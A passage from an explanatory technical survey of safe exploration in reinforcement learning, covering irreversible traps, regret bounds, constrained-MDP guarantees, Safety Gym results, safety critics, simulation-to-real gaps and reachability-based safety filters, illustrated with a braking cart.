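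Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to achieve sublinear regret across sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Suppose an agent in the first environment has settled on $a$ but picks an action at random on 1 per cent of steps. It takes $b$ with probability 0.005 per step, so it has about a 99.3 per cent chance of entering the trap within 1,000 steps. The agent was already earning the maximum reward but had no way to determine this.

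### The assumption that hides the problem

Standard proofs that agents can learn with sublinear regret usually assume that every mistake is recoverable. The most common form of this assumption is *ergodicity*. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines it as the property that some policy can get the agent from any state to any other with probability 1. Nothing in an ergodic environment is truly dangerous, because the agent can always return to the state it was in before a mistake.

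Two other approaches have the same effect. One resets the agent to a starting state after each episode, which for a physical cart means that someone has to repair it and bring it back. The other redefines regret to compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell counts as successful under this definition, since every action available there is equally bad.

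Assuming ergodicity can do more damage than other simplifying assumptions, which are normal in theory and often do little harm. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm built for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a real one because it was designed to ignore catastrophic failure.

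Some researchers have turned ergodicity into a safety rule, under which an agent is safe if it never enters a state it can't leave. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots. But they object that it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, so a robot that cuts planks to length could never make a cut.

### When the agent may refuse

In the two-button case, the agent had to press one of the buttons. Most real systems can decline to act, at least for a while. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask how much that helps. In each round, their agent sees an input $x$ and chooses between two actions. It can *abstain*, which always earns 0, or *commit*, which runs an existing policy on that input. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount.

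The agent also knows that committing earns a positive reward at one input, the origin, which represents thoroughly familiar conditions. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so similar inputs have similar rewards. But when the agent abstains, it does not find out what reward it would have earned by committing.

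Their first theorem concerns agents that always commit in the first round, much as standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite, and committing earns $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$. On a distant input the best choice is to abstain and earn 0. The expected regret from the first round alone is therefore at least

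$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,0 - (1 - L\lVert x_1\rVert)\,\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 = \infty.$$

An average can be infinite even when every input is finite. If the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the sum grows without limit. With $L = 1$, the first commitment usually loses 1 or 3 points, but rare inputs cause losses large enough to dominate the average. Liaw and Plaut note that neither abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first nor committing with some fixed probability helps. The agent has to consider how unfamiliar the input is.

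The result depends on losses being unlimited and having very heavy tails. If the worst possible loss were 1,000 points, the agent could lose no more than that on its first commitment, and could in principle earn it back. Whether the theorem applies to a real system therefore depends on whether its designers can set an upper limit on the harm. Many would refuse to set one for a machine that can kill people.

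The second theorem shows that caution also has limits. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, so all of them are unfamiliar to the agent. The agent is placed in one of two worlds by a fair coin flip. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and $1 - LT$ in the bad world, which is negative when $T$ is larger than $1/L$. Both worlds are consistent with everything the agent knows at the start, and abstaining gives it no further information, so its decision about whether ever to commit cannot depend on which world it is in.

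- If the agent ever commits, there is a probability of 1/2 that it is in the bad world, where that one action costs $LT - 1$. Its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$.
- If the agent never commits, there is a probability of 1/2 that it is in the good world, where it misses 1 point in each of the $T$ rounds. Its expected regret is at least $T/2$.

Both amounts grow in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With $L = 1$ and 100 rounds, the agent's expected regret is at least 49.5 whatever it does.

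This theorem does not show that failures are inevitable, because an agent that always abstains never causes harm. But the agent must either risk a failure or never find out whether it could have been useful. When inputs come from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret. It commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where its data have not already shown that committing is harmful. It still makes mistakes, but the limit on how fast rewards can change keeps each one from being catastrophic.

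### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers environments that never reset, have no fixed set of states, and may change their rules over time. It concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents, which must eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by eventually doing as well as the trap allows.

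Their theorem states that if an agent meets this standard, then for any event $E$, with probability 1,

$$E \text{ happens, or } E \text{ becomes inaccessible.}$$

An event $E$ stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point where nothing it can do would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot or a person with no remaining means of self-destruction would also have lost most other abilities.

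The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it tries some plan only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. A second environment could match the real one exactly until the sixth attempt and then always give the maximum reward. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second, it permanently misses the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

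If destruction stays accessible, the agent carries out the destructive plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 4 in 100,000.

The argument requires that, in the real environment, the agent's prospects never approach maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the *No Heaven* assumption. An agent with such prospects would gain nothing from the imagined sixth attempt and could safely stop exploring. The assumption is mild for most purposes, and the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote try everything even without it.

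The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, and engineers do not build agents that satisfy its definition. It is useful because it shows what is wrong with requiring an agent to be optimal in every possible world. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let a person fly. The only way to find out was to jump. A sensible child leaves the question open, but an agent held to that requirement can't, because the jump works in some computable world.

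AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability, can stop exploring before it has settled such questions. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 after it. At the start, exploring once raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries the second action at step 100 and still gets nothing, the value of trying again falls to at most 0.46, so it does better to stop. The agent can stop because its prior makes some possibilities too unlikely to be worth testing. As a result, it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in every world, and its safety depends on how good its prior is.

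### What a little knowledge buys

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that must obey an unknown safety rule in every round. They observe that learning is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe. Given such a set, their algorithm keeps a list of all the rules that still fit its data. It plays only actions that are safe under every rule on the list, so more actions qualify as the list shrinks.

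Starting with actions known to be safe may still not be enough. Sridharan and Yoo prove a lower bound showing that, for some problems, no safe algorithm achieves diminishing regret. This happens when the actions known to be safe give too little information about the better ones. For example, if an agent knows that one of its three buttons is harmless, pressing that button may teach it nothing about the other two.

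Other positive results rely on different knowledge. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, start with no safe actions at all but assume that the agent survives damage. Their simplest problem has a row of machines, some of which are faulty. Faulty machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ each time the agent uses it, and the agent drops any machine the first time it causes damage. The expected number of uses before that happens is $1/\mu_a$, so if there are $M$ faulty machines, the expected number of times the agent uses a faulty one is at most

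$$\sum_{a=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

For three faulty machines with damage rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the total is $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ uses, and the agent suffers damage at most three times. The machine least likely to do harm accounts for most of these uses. The agent never drops a sound machine, and the bound stays finite however long it continues.

Castellano and colleagues extend the method to sequences of actions. The agent marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state in which the agent has marked every action. In this way, it works backwards from crashes to states where a crash is already unavoidable, which are the supercritical states of Hans and colleagues. The expected number of samples before it has found every unsafe pair of state and action is at most

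$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where $L$ is now the longest delay before damage can show up and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 144,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues admit that it is loose. It also assumes that the agent can sample any state and action at will, and they concede that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model.

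If one of the two buttons is certain to kill, the formula for machines gives a bound of 1, meaning that the agent presses the fatal button at most once. Since one press is enough to kill, this bound offers no protection. A finite limit on failures is useful only if the damage is survivable, as with scratched paint or a blown fuse.

### A known safe policy

An agent with a different kind of prior knowledge can avoid violations altogether, at least as theorists define them. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$, and that it knows $c^0$. It does not know the rewards, the costs of other policies or how the environment moves from state to state.

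The agent begins by repeating the safe policy and recording what happens. For each state and action it keeps a deliberately high estimate of cost, made up of the observed average plus a margin that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. Once these estimates are accurate enough, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. With high probability, every policy that it runs satisfies the constraint. Over $K$ episodes its regret grows roughly as

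$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\tau - c^0},$$

multiplied by factors for the size of the problem.

The denominator is the *slack*, the amount by which the known safe policy stays below the limit on average. If the cart's limit is 0.05 collisions per trip and this policy averages 0.01, the slack is 0.04. If the policy averaged 0.03 instead, the slack would halve to 0.02 and this part of the bound would double.

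Liaw and Plaut explain that slack is useful because it lets the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. The cart could follow its safe policy on 96 per cent of trips and do anything on the other 4 per cent. Since a trip can cause at most one collision, the expected cost would be at most $0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 1 = 0.0496$, which is within the limit. Because the limit is on expected cost, "zero constraint violation" still allows some crashes, here up to 5 per 100 trips on average. The result doesn't apply if the limit is zero, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

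Liu and colleagues give a weaker guarantee when no safe policy is known. The agent must still know that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays. It trains with a Lagrange multiplier against a limit that starts tighter than the real one and gradually relaxes. The total violation stays below a fixed bound however many episodes the agent runs, whereas the bound for the earlier algorithms they compare it with grew as $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. In this total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it, which makes sense for a fuel budget but much less for injuries.

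Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, obtain similar guarantees for agents that pursue several rewards at once, such as speed and low energy use. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy can avoid all violations with high probability, even if it has to estimate that policy's costs as it goes. If it knows neither the policy nor the costs, it first goes through an estimation phase to find a safe policy, and the total violation stays below a constant. Li and colleagues stress that the existence of a safe policy does not protect an agent that does not know it. Their constraints also limit expected cost, so they could still allow the 4 per cent of reckless trips.

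### How much knowledge is enough?

Kosoy writes that the problem of traps "clearly cannot be overcome without using prior knowledge about the environment", and the two-button case proves this. Relying on resets also requires prior knowledge, because someone has to know that the resets will work. An agent that asks a human for help gets the missing knowledge while it runs.

The theorems show that some prior knowledge is needed, but they don't show that it must be a full model. For the two buttons, a single bit of information removes the danger, and a label on the fatal button provides it without a wiring diagram. Liu and colleagues' agent begins with one policy and one number, and learns the dynamics. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could start from a conservative rule-based controller that prioritises avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. An engineer can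 write such a controller without being able to predict everything other drivers will do. For the cart, it may be enough to know that it stays where it is when stationary and that its brakes provide a deceleration of at least 1.8 m/s².

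## How many failures does it take, and can they happen in simulation?

An agent without such knowledge has to learn from its own failures, and researchers have measured how many it needs. Many of these measurements come from Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark that Ray and colleagues published in November 2019, and from its successors.

In Safety Gym, a robot moves around a cluttered floor as a point that slides and turns, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker. Its task is to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target, while avoiding hazards such as danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and fast-moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task has one version with some hazards and one with many, which makes 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the floor at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot just memorise a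 safe route.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and the walker for 100 million.

Suppose a run with one of the simpler robots meets its limit on average from start to finish. Ten million steps make 10,000 episodes, so the run still contains

$$10{,}000 \times 25 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps. For the walker, the figure is 2.5 million. By the benchmark's own standard, both runs would have been safe throughout training.

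These are counts of unsafe steps, which are different from accidents. The danger zones are circles on the floor with no physical effect, and a robot that takes 25 steps to cross one uses up its whole allowance. In the tasks that Wagner and colleagues used, from a later version of the benchmark, steps also count as unsafe if the robot leaves a permitted region or exceeds a speed limit. The 250,000 unsafe steps could therefore be 10,000 crossings of 25 steps each or 250,000 incidents of one step each. A factory might accept either if the harm is a little extra wear, but not if the robot is touching people.

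### What the algorithms achieved

Ray and colleagues compared each method with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that ignored cost in these experiments. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with PPO set to 1. "Lagrangian" marks a version with an adjustable multiplier, and TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Unsafe steps per step of training |
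|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian cut unsafe steps during training by about three quarters but also lost about three quarters of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but cut unsafe steps by only about a third. The walker did worst. With PPO-Lagrangian, its average return rounded to zero, but it still took about a fifth as many unsafe steps as the unconstrained walker. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might exist.

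Those results are seven years old, and most new work uses Safety Gymnasium, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes as Safety Gym's modern successor. Newer methods do better there, though not reliably. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two methods that had substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained algorithm across eight tasks and still earned competitive reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a method, IP3O, on a related set of tasks, also with a limit of 25. IP3O stayed within the limit best, but most of the algorithms tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they kept oscillating around the limit.

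A survey from October 2026, *Physical AI* (2026), concludes that neither Lagrangian methods nor CPO guarantee the safety of any individual trajectory.

### What should count as a failure?

The last column of the table is a normalised *cost rate*, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run meets the limit on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues recommend this measure because a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

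They also admit that the cost rate can hide a bad start. Suppose one agent is unsafe on 2 per cent of its steps throughout 10 million steps of training, while another is unsafe on 20 per cent of its first million steps and none of the rest. Both have 200,000 unsafe steps and a cost rate of 0.02, but only the second has learned to be safe. On real hardware, the second might have destroyed its robot before learning this.

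The total number of violations matters more when each one breaks something. If the rate of violations stays constant, an agent that trains ten times as long does ten times the damage.

*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, counts only the cost above the limit, and reports this overshoot as an average over training, divided by the limit. P3O, a version of PPO with a built-in penalty, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks. It also had the largest overshoot on all but one task, and on a task where a humanoid has to obey a speed limit, its average overshoot was larger than the cost limit. Comparing only the finished policies would not have revealed this. But the measure ignores harm below the limit, so the run with 250,000 unsafe steps could get a perfect score of zero. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every cost because equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

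None of these measures distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give an example in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden zone without entering it. Two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other never has more than three. They consider the second path better exploration because they think it does less harm and teaches the agent more about where the boundary lies.

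Eckel and colleagues divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over training. If both example paths lasted 50 steps, they would score 0.16 and 0.06. The measure is calculated separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour later does not lower the score for a dangerous start, and the average can be restricted to the worst batches.

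This suits harm that builds up over time, such as a motor overheating, but is less useful for collisions, where the first unsafe step may do all the damage.

### Learning to predict failures

An agent could fail less often if it recognised danger before the harm occurred. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a second neural network, the *safety critic*, to estimate $Q_C(s,a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to a failure later in the episode. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy. If the estimate for that action is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

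The critic also learns from failures, so it may wrongly rate an untried action as safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train it to overestimate danger. Each update raises the danger estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic then tends to rate unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than they are.

The threshold depends on how often the agent has failed recently:

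$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable chance of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the average in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 0.05 and a recent average of 0.03, an action passes only if its estimate is at most 0.0002. If the recent average is above the limit, the threshold is negative. No probability can be that low, so the agent always takes the least dangerous action it has found.

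Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that if $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ as training proceeds, the total number of failures in $T$ steps grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|S||A|\,T}.$$

Under this bound, an agent that trains 100 times as long may have ten times as many failures in total, so its failure rate falls to a tenth. But the total number of failures the bound allows never stops growing, and the bound contains an unspecified constant. It also depends on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. An engineer therefore could not use it to calculate how many robots training would require.

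They tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds. In another, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. The critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, and the agents earned similar or better reward.

It did not eliminate failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent cannot avoid all failures if it learns purely online from a signal that appears only on failure. Even with the limit set to zero, their agents failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate, but failures dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. In the car task, giving the agent 1,000 samples labelled safe or unsafe before training lowered the failure rate significantly. The labels are prior knowledge,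 though, because whoever provides them has to know where the traps are.

### Failing in simulation first

Halving the number of failures is not enough if each one wrecks a robot. The usual reply is that the agent can fail in simulation instead. Ray and colleagues agree that unsafe exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in a simulator. The problem is harder when the agent has to keep learning after it leaves the simulator.

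*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), a method that splits training into two phases. In the first, the agent practises where failures do no damage, and it has to visit unsafe states so that a safety critic can learn from them. In the second, the agent learns a harder task while the critic blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high.

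In one test, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5 per cent of the time during the second phase, about a third as often as without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1 per cent. A simulated hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the unconstrained agent rotated it better.

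Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase keeps the discounted probability of failure below a chosen threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. It also assumes that in every non-failure state, some action may lead to another non-failure state. This last assumption does not hold once the cart is too close to the wall to stop.

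By default, the critic multiplies the weight of a failure by a discount factor of 0.7 for each step it lies in the future, and it blocks actions that score above 0.1. A crash certain to happen seven steps from now scores $0.7^7$, or about 0.08, so the critic allows the action. One step later the score is about 0.12 and the critic blocks the action, but by then a fast cart may be unable to stop. A discount factor closer to 1 would give earlier warning, but the critic would have to predict further ahead.

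The more recent *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) aims for no mistakes at all, using two separate policies. A *safety policy* learns only how to get out of trouble, practising in simulation from arbitrary starting states. The researchers then freeze it and train a second policy to reach different goals. The safety policy takes over whenever the predicted danger is too high.

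The experiments used two tasks in which doing nothing leads to failure. In one, a cart must move to different positions while keeping a pole balanced on top. In the other, a drone must fly to different points without tilting too far. The safety policies were trained for 2 million steps on the cart task and 2.5 million on the drone task. The goal-reaching policies were then trained for 500,000 and 1 million steps, respectively.

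The number of mistakes depended on how good the safety policy was. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart that differed only in their random seeds, and used each in three training runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any run, while the worst allowed more than 25. The drone made at most 7 mistakes in a run, and some runs had none.

The cart's mistakes all happened while the safety policy was in control. The cart had switched to that policy too late, in states that had seldom come up in the policy's training. When the researchers made the switch happen earlier, every run was free of mistakes, but the cart reached far fewer of its goals. Even with the later switch, it reached about 70 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent for an agent that ignored safety.

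An engineer with four such policies would have to find out which one is safe. The best one had no failures in 1.5 million steps, or at least 3,000 episodes. If the episodes were independent, that record would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 episodes, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In these tests, the goal-reaching policy was also learning in simulation. The mistakes therefore came from gaps in training, and differences between the simulator and a real cart could add more.

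### Failures that someone has already recorded

An agent can also learn from records of past failures instead of new ones. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot arm that lifts objects out of containers, and counted any contact with the container as a violation. The researchers collected 1 million steps from a scripted controller with some random noise and labelled them safe or unsafe. SAFER uses both kinds of example to learn a set of basic movements in which safe actions are likely and unsafe ones unlikely. A new agent then learns each task by combining these movements.

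The table shows the average number of violations in 50,000 steps on six test tasks. PARROT is an earlier method that also learns basic movements from recorded data, but only from good examples.

| Task | Learning from scratch | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 |

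SAFER had the fewest violations on every task and was the most successful, completing between 21 and 89 per cent of its attempts. Agents that learned from scratch almost never succeeded. On three of the six tasks, PARROT, which had seen only good examples, committed more violations than an agent that had seen no examples. Slack and colleagues explain that a model trained only on safe behaviour can give a high probability to unsafe actions because it was never trained to distinguish the two.

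Learning from expert demonstrations has a similar weakness. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tested one such method on Safety Gymnasium. On two tasks, its agent took 76 per cent fewer unsafe steps than an unconstrained agent, but it still took about 70 and 57 per episode, more than twice the usual limit of 25.

Recorded data can therefore spare a new agent many failures, but the best results here relied on failures that had already happened. Relying on past failures makes sense in fields such as driving, where people have had many accidents and recorded them. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle where there are no unsafe examples and no way to simulate them.

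### From the simulator to the world

A simulator never matches the world exactly, and training can make small differences dangerous. Suppose the simulated cart brakes at 2 m/s². Because it loses a point for every second, it learns to brake as late as it can. At 4 metres per second it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16}{4} = 4 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so it starts braking 4 metres from its mark. On a wet track that allows only 1.7 m/s², it needs 4.7 metres, and it reaches the mark still moving at about 1.5 metres per second. A cautious driver would have left a margin. The trained agent left none, because in the simulator a margin only wasted time.

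*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a milder example. Its method builds knowledge of the constraints into the agent's actions, and violations stay close to zero throughout training. In an air hockey task, however, fast movements of the robot arm may cause small violations because the model of the arm omits the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

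A common remedy is to vary the simulator's physics at random, so that the agent has to cope with many versions of the world. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with the friction and weight of their four-legged robot. If the simulated cart sometimes had weak brakes, the agent would learn to brake earlier. This works only for differences the designer has thought to vary, so training with weak brakes would not prepare the agent for a child on the track.

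In 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted that agents would increasingly be trained directly in the real world, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. Engineers can write equations for how a robot's legs move, but they have no comparable equations for how a patient will react to medical advice. If the prediction is right, simulation will be least useful in areas like medicine, where failures do the most harm to people.

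The evidence for such a shift in robotics is mixed. Safe-exploration research still relies heavily on simulators, and some of what agents learn there carries over to the real world. SafeVLA applies constrained training to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Physical AI* reports that it reduced safety violations on a benchmark without lowering task success, and that it transferred to some real pick-up tasks.

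Simulation also needs knowledge that penalty methods were supposed to do without. Before the cart can crash in software, someone has to program the wall as solid and specify how hard the brakes work. An engineer who knows that much can calculate the stopping distance directly. The calculation is much harder for a four-legged robot on rough ground, because a proof of safety has to cover every state the robot could reach, while a simulator only has to compute the next state from the current one. Practising failures in software makes most sense for systems like this, which engineers can simulate well but cannot yet analyse.

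## What can be worked out about safety before the agent acts?

A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$. An engineer who knows this can tell which states are safe without running a single trial. The cart can stop in time if

$$d > \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

Suppose the cart is travelling at 4 metres per second, 3 metres from the wall. It has not crashed, and its bump sensor still reads zero. But it needs 4 metres to stop, so even at full braking it will hit the wall one second later at 2 metres per second. No policy can prevent this, however long the agent has trained. The cart could have stopped a metre short of the wall if it had started braking two metres earlier at the same speed.

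Engineers can calculate the cart's stopping distance from a few facts about the cart, without crashing it. They can do the same kind of analysis for other machines, although the mathematics soon gets harder.

### What the analysis needs

The engineer first has to define failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* does this with a *safety margin* $g(s)$, a number that is negative in exactly the states that must never occur. For the cart, the margin can be its distance from the wall, $g = d$, which is negative when the cart is past the wall's surface. The analysis covers only the failures defined by the margin, so a proof based on this one does not rule out the cart hitting a person.

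The engineer also needs a model of the dynamics, which predicts how each action changes the state, and bounds on whatever the model leaves out, such as gusts of wind, worn brakes or errors in the distance sensor. The engineer must know how large these disturbances can get, but not how likely they are. The last requirement is a safe start, because no analysis can prevent a crash if the cart begins 3 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second.

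Much of what can be worked out before the agent acts is ordinary engineering knowledge. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from physical laws and look up the largest force a motor can apply in its data sheet. Brunke and colleagues treat such actuator limits as constraints on the action, alongside constraints on the state such as keeping a car in its lane. They also split the model into a part known in advance and an uncertain part. If the uncertain part has a known bound, the analysis can treat it as another disturbance.

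An engineer can also write down rules of conduct before a self-driving car has driven anywhere, and leave the agent to learn how to drive quickly and smoothly within them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of driving in the correct lane, obeying the speed limit and never running a red light. Traffic rules can also narrow the range of behaviour the engineer expects from other people. Assuming that oncoming drivers will stay on their side of the road gives the car far more freedom, but offers no protection against a driver who swerves.

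A known fallback policy can replace a good deal of modelling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the robot can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps and then stay stopped. An aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, can fly in a holding circle instead. The paper also assumes a bound on the noise and a limit on how sharply the robot's response can change between similar states. With these assumptions and some recorded motion data, the method can compute a region that contains every position the robot might reach, without using the robot's equations of motion.

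The analysis still assumes that the robot senses all obstacles accurately and instantly, and the number of samples needed to estimate the limit on the robot's response grows quickly with the number of state variables. It is "black-box" only in the sense that it doesn't require the robot's equations, and several other important facts about the robot must still be supplied.

### Some states are already lost

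Blocking only the actions that lead straight into the failure set would not keep the cart safe. When the cart is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second, no action causes a crash in the next tenth of a second, so the rule would allow every action, including speeding up. By the time the rule blocked anything, it would be too late for braking to prevent a crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. It must therefore avoid both the failure set and the states from which failure can no longer be avoided, which Hans and colleagues call supercritical.

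The remaining states form the safe set. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the two conditions that a safe control-invariant set $C$ must meet:

- No state in $C$ is a failure.
- From every state in $C$, at least one action leads to a state that is also in $C$.

These conditions are enough to keep an agent safe forever. If it starts in $C$, it has an action that keeps it there, and after taking that action it will have another. The agent therefore never has to plan the whole sequence of safe actions in advance.

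Many sets meet both conditions. A cart standing still in front of the wall can stay there, so the states with $v = 0$ form a control-invariant set, but keeping the cart in this set would mean never letting it move. The states with $d > v^2/2$ form a larger set, which corresponds to assuming that the brakes are half as strong as they are. The largest is the set where $d > v^2/4$ (strictly, it also includes the states where the cart stops just as it touches the wall). Engineers want the largest set they can find, because leaving out safe states restricts the agent unnecessarily.

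### Working backwards from failure

For most machines there is no neat formula like $v^2/4$. The general method, *backward reachability*, starts with the failure set and works out which states lead to it whatever the agent does. It computes a value for each state,

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. The state is safe if $V(s)$ is zero or more.

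The formula resembles those that reinforcement learning uses to add up future rewards, but it takes a minimum instead of a sum, so a long stretch of comfortable driving cannot make up for one crash.

Since $V$ appears on both sides, a computer finds it by repetition. It starts with $V = g$ at every point on a grid of states, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats until nothing changes. The cart needs only a tiny grid if time moves in steps of one second and the speed is 0, 2 or 4 metres per second. Braking from 4 to 2 takes the cart 3 metres forward, and braking from 2 to 0 takes it 1 metre. These are the values at 3 metres from the wall:

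| Speed | At the start | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 m/s | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 m/s | 3 | 0 | −1 |

At the start, all three states look equally good because the cart is 3 metres from the wall in each. The first pass calculates one second ahead and shows that the fastest cart will be touching the wall. The second shows that it will still be moving then and would need another metre to stop. A third pass changes nothing. The final values are exactly $d - v^2/4$, the gap that remains when the cart has stopped.

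The same procedure can allow for disturbances by assuming that the worst one always happens. If $w$ is the disturbance, the formula becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{w} V(s') \Big\}.$$

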